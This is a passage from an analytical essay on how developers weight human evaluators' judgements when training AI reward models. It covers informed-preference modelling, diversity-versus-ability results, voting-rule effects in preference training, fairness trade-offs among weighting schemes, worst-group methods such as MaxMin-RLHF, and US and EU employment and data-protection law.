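The simulated oracle is meant to use knowledge without giving knowledgeable people extra votes. It relies on a method that the political scientist Scott Althaus applied to American election surveys. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) compared people's stated preferences with estimates of what they would have preferred if fully informed. Survey respondents state their preferences, give demographic details and answer some factual questions about politics. The analyst then uses a statistical model to estimate how preferences vary with knowledge among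 otherwise similar people, sets everybody's knowledge score to the maximum while leaving their other traits unchanged, and adds up the predicted preferences.

Suppose 100 evaluators, 60 from cities and 40 from the countryside, vote on whether a chatbot should discuss experimental medical treatments. The developer also tests how much they know about such treatments.

| Group | Well informed | Of these, in favour | Poorly informed | Of these, in favour |
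|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 40 | 30 (75%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Countryside | 10 | 4 (40%) | 30 | 6 (20%) |

A simple count gives 50% in favour. Counting only the well-informed evaluators gives 34 out of 50, or 68%, but 80% of those people live in cities. The correction assumes that all 60 city evaluators would vote like the informed ones in their group, and likewise for the 40 from the countryside:

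0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 40% = 61%

This keeps each group's share of the vote, but 61% is the right answer only under several assumptions. The first is that knowledge causes the difference in opinion within each group. If the ten informed country evaluators favour discussion because they used to work in hospitals, and teaching their neighbours would not change anyone's mind, the right figure is 55%. If the same is also true in the cities, it is 50%.

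The analyst must also divide people into the right groups. Ignoring where they live would give 68% again, and adding another trait, such as religion, might move the estimate in either direction. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, uses a 2017 British survey to show how much the choice of traits can matter. His main model raised support for staying in the European Union from 49.4% to 54.5%. Leaving out party and union membership raised it to 55.7%, while adding a measure of authoritarian attitudes lowered it to 51.9%. All three models produced a majority for staying, but the estimated effect of knowledge ranged from 2.5 to 6.3 points.

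The method also needs enough informed people in every group. With only ten informed people in the countryside, the 95% interval for their 40% runs from about 17% to 69%, so the overall result could be anywhere from 52% to 72%, even if the city figure were exact. Assuming that knowledge has the same effect in both groups would narrow the range, but the effect may differ between them. Ahlstrom-Vij's main model estimated 67 parameters, and he would not use one like it for fewer than about 1,000 voters. With about four judgements per comparison, as in MultiPref, a developer would have to pool many different questions.

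Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the estimates reveal what people really want. If someone supports cutting immigration only because they wrongly think it will help the economy, they will regret that choice when they learn the facts. This is plausible when a false belief explains the choice, but less so when people become informed because of their existing values. Ingham and Wiens object that a model can't correct for unmeasured motives or personality traits. This problem is serious in AI feedback because the usual demographic traits barely predict how a new person will judge.

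A developer can test the first assumption by briefing a randomly chosen half of the panel. The experiment on tweets used this design, and telling raters about a tweet's dialect changed their ratings. Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that a few days of information can replace years of following politics, but a briefing may be enough for a narrow question about one kind of chatbot answer.

### Can diversity beat ability?

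Some defenders of equal votes say that broad groups make better decisions than groups of experts. Lu Hong and Scott Page modeled this idea mathematically in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, people take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further.

Suppose four drafts of an answer score 1, 2, 3 and 4. One editor can turn either of the two worst drafts into the one that scores 3, but can't improve that one further. A second editor can't improve the two worst drafts but can turn the 3 into the 4. Starting from a random draft, the first editor averages 3.25 and the second averages 2.75. Two editors like the first still average 3.25, while the first and second together always reach 4.

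Hong and Page proved that, under their assumptions, a random group will outperform a group of the best individuals if both come from a large enough pool. The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She pointed out that in a large enough pool, the "best" group consists of copies of the single best problem solver, while the random group is large enough to include that solver and everyone else needed to find the best solution. The result therefore follows almost directly from the assumptions and has little bearing on real teams of experts, who are not copies of one another.

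The model also assumes that everyone agrees which draft is better, so it can't show that diverse panels make better decisions about abortion. It fits red-teaming more closely, since a second tester who thinks like the first will find few new faults. Even where diversity helps, it doesn't follow that everyone should have an equal vote, because, as Estlund observes, experts could listen to everybody and then be the only ones to vote.

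### How far evaluators resemble voters

Evaluators are few, they work for pay and nobody elected them. The developer writes their questions and can discard their answers. Maya therefore has no claim to an equal vote just because she took the job. If anyone has such a claim, it is the people the system will affect, and their claim bears on Maya's vote only if she is there to represent them.

Equal weights may not give the public an equal say. If a group makes up 20% of users but only 5 of 100 evaluators, equal weights give it 5% of the influence. To raise this to 20%, each of the five would need 4.75 times the weight of each other evaluator. Such weights correct for who was hired and are not based on anyone's competence. Recruiting more members of the group would be better.

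Chatbots also have a different kind of power from the governments that concern Brennan and Estlund. Governments force people to obey, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's views on abortion can often use another one. Brennan's demand for competent voters and Estlund's demand for general acceptance therefore have less force for chatbots. They lose less force when a school has chosen the chatbot its pupils use, or when competing systems learn from similar evaluators. Switching also doesn't protect people whom a chatbot insults in conversations with others.

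Brennan's point about incentives also applies poorly to evaluators. An evaluator's vote may be one of only four on a comparison, so it often matters. The developer can also pay evaluators for the time it takes to look things up, so it may be at fault if the panel is ill-informed.

The voting analogy fits better when applied to combining preferences. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues (2024) urge developers to use social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn many preferences into one decision. A developer could use an explicit voting rule to combine evaluators' rankings before training the reward model, or train a model to predict how different people would judge an answer and then simulate a vote among a representative group.

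Developers who train a model on pooled preference votes are using a voting rule, even if they never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference training on such votes amounts to a Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. Suppose 60 of 100 evaluators prefer answer A to answer B. The developer adds a third answer, a slightly worse copy of B, and everyone judges every pair. A gets 60 votes against each of the others, or 120 in total. B gets 40 against A and 100 against its copy, or 140 in total, so B now ranks first although most evaluators prefer A. Every evaluator had the same weight, but the developer's choice of answers reversed the result. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) also proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that, when rewards have a simple linear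 form, common training methods can rank an answer below one that every evaluator likes less.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a trial that supporters of representative panels can cite. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This shows that public input need not make a system less capable, but not that the public chose better principles. The participants were also all Americans, who are only some of the people who use such systems.

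Those who prefer experts can answer that a representative panel may share the public's mistakes. That is a good reason to rely on experts for doses and contract clauses, but a weaker one for the disclaimers the three psychiatrists disagreed about, because they disagreed partly about what matters most.

Coyne's remedy of using different evaluators for different questions would give both sides a role. Experts could judge whether an output is true. A representative panel could then read their findings and vote on whether the system should produce it, with equal weight for each member and no test afterwards. The experts would still have some influence on the vote, since whoever writes the briefing decides which facts the panel sees. Ingham and Wiens have the same worry about the organisers of a voting lottery. That influence would be smaller if experts who disagree wrote separate briefings, though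 someone would still have to choose the experts.

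## Weighting schemes, their costs and the law

Suppose a developer has 1,000 evaluators, 200 of whom belong to an ethnic minority, and counts each minority member's judgement half as much as anyone else's. The minority then has a total weight of 100 and everyone else has 800, so the minority's share of the influence falls from 20% to 11%. Other ways of choosing the weights have their own drawbacks, and some may be illegal if they affect who gets work or what it pays.

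### Three measures that can conflict

A reliability score is calibrated within groups if evaluators with the same score are equally accurate on new questions, whatever their group. The rate of wrongful exclusion is the proportion of good evaluators whom the developer rejects, and a fair scheme might keep it the same in every group. A group's share of influence is its total weight divided by everyone's total weight. The developer can compare this share with the group's share of evaluators or users.

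Suppose that strong evaluators are right 80% of the time and weak ones 60%. The majority group has 800 evaluators, of whom 600 are strong, and the minority group has 200, of whom 120 are strong. Average accuracy is 75% in the majority and 72% in the minority. The developer keeps only the evaluators who pass a test. At the majority's pass mark, 90% of strong evaluators and 30% of weak ones pass, in either group. If the minority had a higher pass mark, 75% of its strong evaluators and 12.5% of its weak ones would pass. If it had a lower one, 95% of the strong and 45% of the weak would pass.

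| Minority's pass mark | Passers who are strong (majority / minority) | Strong people excluded (majority / minority) | Minority's share of passers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the majority's | 90% / 82% | 10% / 10% | 18% |
| Higher | 90% / 90% | 10% / 25% | 14% |
| Lower | 90% / 76% | 10% / 5% | 20% |

Each pass mark satisfies one measure and fails the other two. If the mark is the same for everyone, strong people in both groups are equally likely to pass, but a pass is weaker evidence that a minority member is strong because a larger share of the minority is weak. Raising the minority's mark until a pass is equally strong evidence in both groups excludes a quarter of the minority's strong members.

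A perfect test would remove the conflict between calibration and wrongful exclusion, because all the strong people would pass and nobody else would. The minority would still make up only 120 of the 720 passers, or 17%. Better testing can't restore the minority's share if the groups really differ. That share matters a great deal when the evaluators represent the public and little when they are checking drug doses.

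### What each scheme gives up

Suppose each factual question goes to four randomly chosen majority members and one minority member, and that their errors are independent. The table compares seven schemes, assuming that the developer eventually learns everyone's accuracy and breaks ties with a coin toss.

| Scheme | Minority's influence | Factual verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 89.0% |
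| Half weight for the minority | 11% | 89.0% |
| Individual testing only | 18% | 90.3% |
| Group average that fades with testing | 18% | 89.0%, rising to 90.3% |
| Tested weights, then group shares restored | 20% | 90.3% |
| Tested weights, capped at two to one | 19% | 89.8% |
| Tested weights for facts, equal weights for contested questions | 18% on facts, 20% on contested questions | 90.3% |

If one of five evaluators belongs to the minority, halving that member's weight cuts their share of the total weight by nearly half. It doesn't improve accuracy, because at either weight the member decides every two-two split and can't change any other result. The reduction is also larger than the log-odds formula justifies. With average accuracies of 75% for the majority and 72% for the minority, the formula gives a minority member 0.86 times the weight of a majority member. Half weight would be right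 only if the minority averaged about 63%.

The lost influence does matter on contested questions. In the earlier example, where two equally careful groups preferred opposite answers, a 20% minority reduced the reward model's lead for the majority's answer to 0.57. Halving the minority's weights would raise that lead to 0.75.

**Individual testing** gives the best accuracy without using anyone's group, but it takes many gold questions. With 10 questions and a pass mark of 8, the developer will misjudge about a third of the strong evaluators and a sixth of the weak ones. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 36, those error rates fall to about 6% and 5%. Testing can also fail if the questions are harder for one group for reasons unrelated to the work.

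Data on individual evaluators can also help where there are no right answers. In Raj's analysis of PRISM, fitting a separate line for each person reduced prediction error by 7.0%, or by 8.6% when the lines were shrunk towards the population average. The same method reduced error by 9.7% on the PluriHarms harm ratings. But it made predictions worse with two of three reward models built on Llama-type systems and trained to score coherence, so a developer would need to test it on its own reward model.

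**A group average that fades** helps most before anyone has taken a test. In the example, the minority's share of the influence barely changes, from 17.7% at the start to 17.9% at the end, but influence within the group shifts from weak members to strong ones. Each member starts with a log-odds weight of 0.94, which testing raises to 1.39 for strong members and lowers to 0.41 for weak ones. The scheme needs data on group membership, and it needs gold questions because the initial penalty never fades without them.

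For **restoring group shares**, the developer starts with tested weights inside each group, then multiplies all the minority's weights by the same number, here about 1.15, so that they add up to 20% of the total. In panels with one minority member and four majority members, this never changes a verdict, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. The method loses more accuracy when the groups differ more. If only 10 of the 200 minority members were strong, the multiplier would be about 2.5, and a weak minority member would count 73% as much as a strong majority member, while the correct figure for a factual question would be 29%.

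**A cap on weights** limits the harm from bad estimates. In the table, it lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. The effect is larger in the earlier trio, where one favoured evaluator could outvote the other two. A cap just below two to one would turn that rule into a simple majority, which is less accurate if the developer has estimated the favoured evaluator's reliability correctly but more accurate if it has badly overestimated it. A cap needs no extra data, but it protects careless evaluators, whose weight can't fall below half of the best evaluator's, and it can't stop a large bloc from repeating a shared mistake.

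**Treating factual and contested questions separately** avoids most of the conflict between accuracy and influence, since the developer uses tested weights only for questions whose answers can be checked. Collecting and sorting the judgements takes extra work. If the developer wrongly classifies a dispute about how cautious a chatbot should be as factual, minority views will count as errors again. If it wrongly classifies a question about a dose as contested, laypeople may outvote the pharmacists. The tests that separate errors from differences in values can help with borderline cases.

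### Protecting the worst-served group

A developer can also drop fixed weights and train the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first group evaluators by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the models. Then, at each step of the chatbot's training, they find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the chatbot to raise that group's reward. The minority in the example would therefore have either all the influence or none at each step.

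Their experiments show why a single reward model can be a problem. With equal numbers of simulated users from two groups, the model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 71.6% of that group's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

On another pair of groups, the MaxMin chatbot beat the original model 57.8% of the time by one group's preferences and 55.6% by the other's. A chatbot trained on a single reward learned from a ten-to-one mixture of the two groups won 56.0% and 45.0% of the time. But MaxMin seems to have learned from evenly split groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward learned from an even mixture, which won 55.9% and 52.6%. GPT-4 stood in for the evaluators and judged the results on only 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points could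 be chance.

MaxMin applies no fixed penalty to small groups, but it still has to learn each group's preferences from that group's own data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin did badly when the minority supplied less than about 20% of the data. They add a layer to the reward model and train that layer on everyone's comparisons to learn which features people value. The model then needs each group's own data only to learn how much that group values each feature.

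They tested this on film reviews, where the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted short, positive text, and on mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score. A model trained with perfect knowledge of the preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
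|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Pooling helped most when the minority was small. At minority shares of 15% and 20%, it did worse than MaxMin on mathematics, perhaps because the groups had less in common on that task and the minority had enough data of its own. The minority in the running example is 20% of evaluators, so the better method would depend on the task. Both groups' preferences came from formulas, and real people's preferences might have been harder to learn.

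Shirali and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that preference data can't show which group is worst off. Suppose the majority's rewards for answers A and B are 4 and 1, and the minority's are 0 and 2. The lower reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so MaxMin chooses B. If the minority's rewards were instead 5 and 7, the lower reward would be 4 for A and 1 for B, so MaxMin would choose A. No number of comparisons can distinguish these two cases, because the minority's choices depend only on the difference between its rewards, which is 2 in both.

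Averaging the groups' rewards avoids this problem, since adding 5 to one group's rewards raises the average for both answers equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak assumptions, only averages and other weighted sums have this property. They prefer the plain average across people because unequal weights need a strong justification. But an average can still serve a minority badly.

Another way round the objection is to measure every group on a common scale. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, score a model from 0 to 1 by how closely its answers to survey questions match each group's predicted opinions. They then give more weight to groups with low past scores:

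weight is proportional to exp((1 − past score) / 0.1)

If the majority's past score is 0.8 and the minority's is 0.6, the minority gets 88% of the weight. Every group keeps some weight, and the method uses a plain average when the scores are nearly equal, such as 0.8 and 0.7 on every question.

Srewa and colleagues report that this improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging throughout. It also usually gave a higher average score across groups than a rule that attends only to the worst-served group. When a Llama model ranked answers to American opinion questions, that rule raised the worst-served group's score from 0.285 to 0.294 but lowered the average across groups from 0.499 to 0.434. With the smallest model, however, the rule had the higher average on one task, 0.823 to 0.780. All the tests used multiple-choice surveys and models with at most three billion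 parameters.

These methods suit contested questions rather than factual ones. If most of a group wrongly believes that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president, training the chatbot to get higher ratings from that group would make it less accurate.

### Hiring and pay in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An accurate group average is no defence. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. In Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that average but ruled against the department, because the law protects individuals and many women do not live longer than the average man.

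So if Maya, the minority evaluator in the earlier example, were an employee, the developer could not justify paying her $16 instead of $20 by pointing to her ethnic group's real average. A 1991 amendment also bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of race, sex or the other protected traits when selecting people for jobs or promotion. Both the higher and the lower pass marks for the minority would break this rule. So would a hiring score that shrank Maya's result towards her group's average, even though it would be better calibrated.

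A different law covers age discrimination. It protects workers aged 40 and over, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that it does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. Extra pay for evaluators aged 55 to 64 could still disadvantage people in their forties or late sixties, and some states also protect younger workers.

Many evaluators are hired as contractors, and Title VII covers only employees. Courts look at how much control the company has over the work, so someone called a contractor may still legally be an employee. Those who really are contractors can sue under Section 1981, which dates from 1866 and forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. It covers ethnic ancestry, so Maya could use it to challenge a pay cut based on her ethnic group. It does not cover sex, and it requires proof that the discrimination was intentional.

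An employer who relies on degrees or typing speed may be liable for disparate impact, the American legal term for indirect discrimination, even though these are not protected traits. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971 in Griggs v. Duke Power, where an employer required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. These requirements were not significantly related to doing the job well, and they excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers.

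The three steps of a claim appear in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that advises the government on law:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice, such as requiring a degree, causes the unequal effect.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
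3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller effect.

A gold-question test might be such an alternative to a degree requirement. If it identified good evaluators equally well and excluded fewer people from the minority, a developer who insisted on degrees would have a weak case at the third step.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing these claims. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). HR Dive reported that officials had 45 days to review pending cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close pending complaints that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan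 Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*.

In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact unconstitutional. The Office would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and would allow liability only where intentional discrimination is significantly likely. On that reading, a degree requirement for evaluators would almost always survive a disparate impact challenge. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices.

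Developers can still lose in court because the opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds judges, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that private claims and claims under state law survive. Seyfarth Shaw expects private plaintiffs to challenge electronic hiring tools now that the EEOC has withdrawn. One worker has sued the EEOC over its policy of closing complaints.

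Developers who want to restore a minority's share through hiring or pay face the opposite risk. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion test because white firefighters had done better than others. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance.

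On 6 July 2026, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The guidelines had described when employers could take voluntary measures against imbalances and rely on a "good faith" defence (Djuric, 2026, *US federal*).

### Reweighting labels already collected

The legal position is different if a developer pays Anna and Maya equally but later gives Maya's labels less weight. Title VII governs employment, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that a worker challenging a job transfer must show some harm to an identifiable term or condition of employment. The weight on Maya's labels in the reward model's likelihood changes neither her pay nor her hours, so a claim based on the weight alone would probably fail. For the same reason, developers have more freedom to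 restore a minority's share of the data by reweighting labels than by changing whom they hire.

That freedom disappears if the weights later affect the workers. A vendor might use the weights to decide whom to invite back, promote or suspend, and the old labels would then be part of an employment decision. To keep training weights out of employment decisions, a developer could store them where the people who assign work can't see them, and set pay by hours or by individual test results.

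### Data and AI rules in the European Union

This distinction matters less in European law, because its data-protection rules cover labels as well as pay. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as long as the developer can link a label to an identifiable person. It generally forbids using data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but people must give it freely, and it is doubtful that they can when the company asking also controls their pay.

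Age, sex and education are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, although a developer still needs a lawful basis for using them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information can count as sensitive if it indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, so a developer can't safely avoid the rule by replacing ethnicity with a feature that reveals it. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, which could include automatically dismissing an evaluator for a low reliability score.

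These limits make fairness checks difficult, because a developer can't compare calibration or wrongful exclusion between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly addresses this by letting providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, other data won't do, and they protect the data and delete it afterwards. The exception allows them to check the weights, but doesn't give them general permission to weight people by ethnicity.

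The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, to examine it for bias, and to manage how it is labelled. A general chatbot is not usually high-risk, so these rules won't apply to most of the labels discussed here. But the high-risk list includes software that allocates work according to personal traits or evaluates workers' performance, so a tool that scores evaluators could be high-risk even when the chatbot they are training is not.

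The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for employment systems to as late as December 2027 and extending the exception for bias checks to other AI systems and models. Developers need to check the text and dates in force before relying on the exception.

Contractors have more protection in Europe than in the United States. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that EU employment-equality law can protect a self-employed person whose client refuses to renew a contract because of his sexual orientation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers self-employed people who find work through digital platforms, forbids the platforms' automated systems from using personal data to infer ethnic origin or health, and requires a human to decide whether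 to suspend someone's account. A platform that used typing logs to guess which evaluators had a disability would therefore have a legal problem even if it had not yet weighted anyone's ratings.
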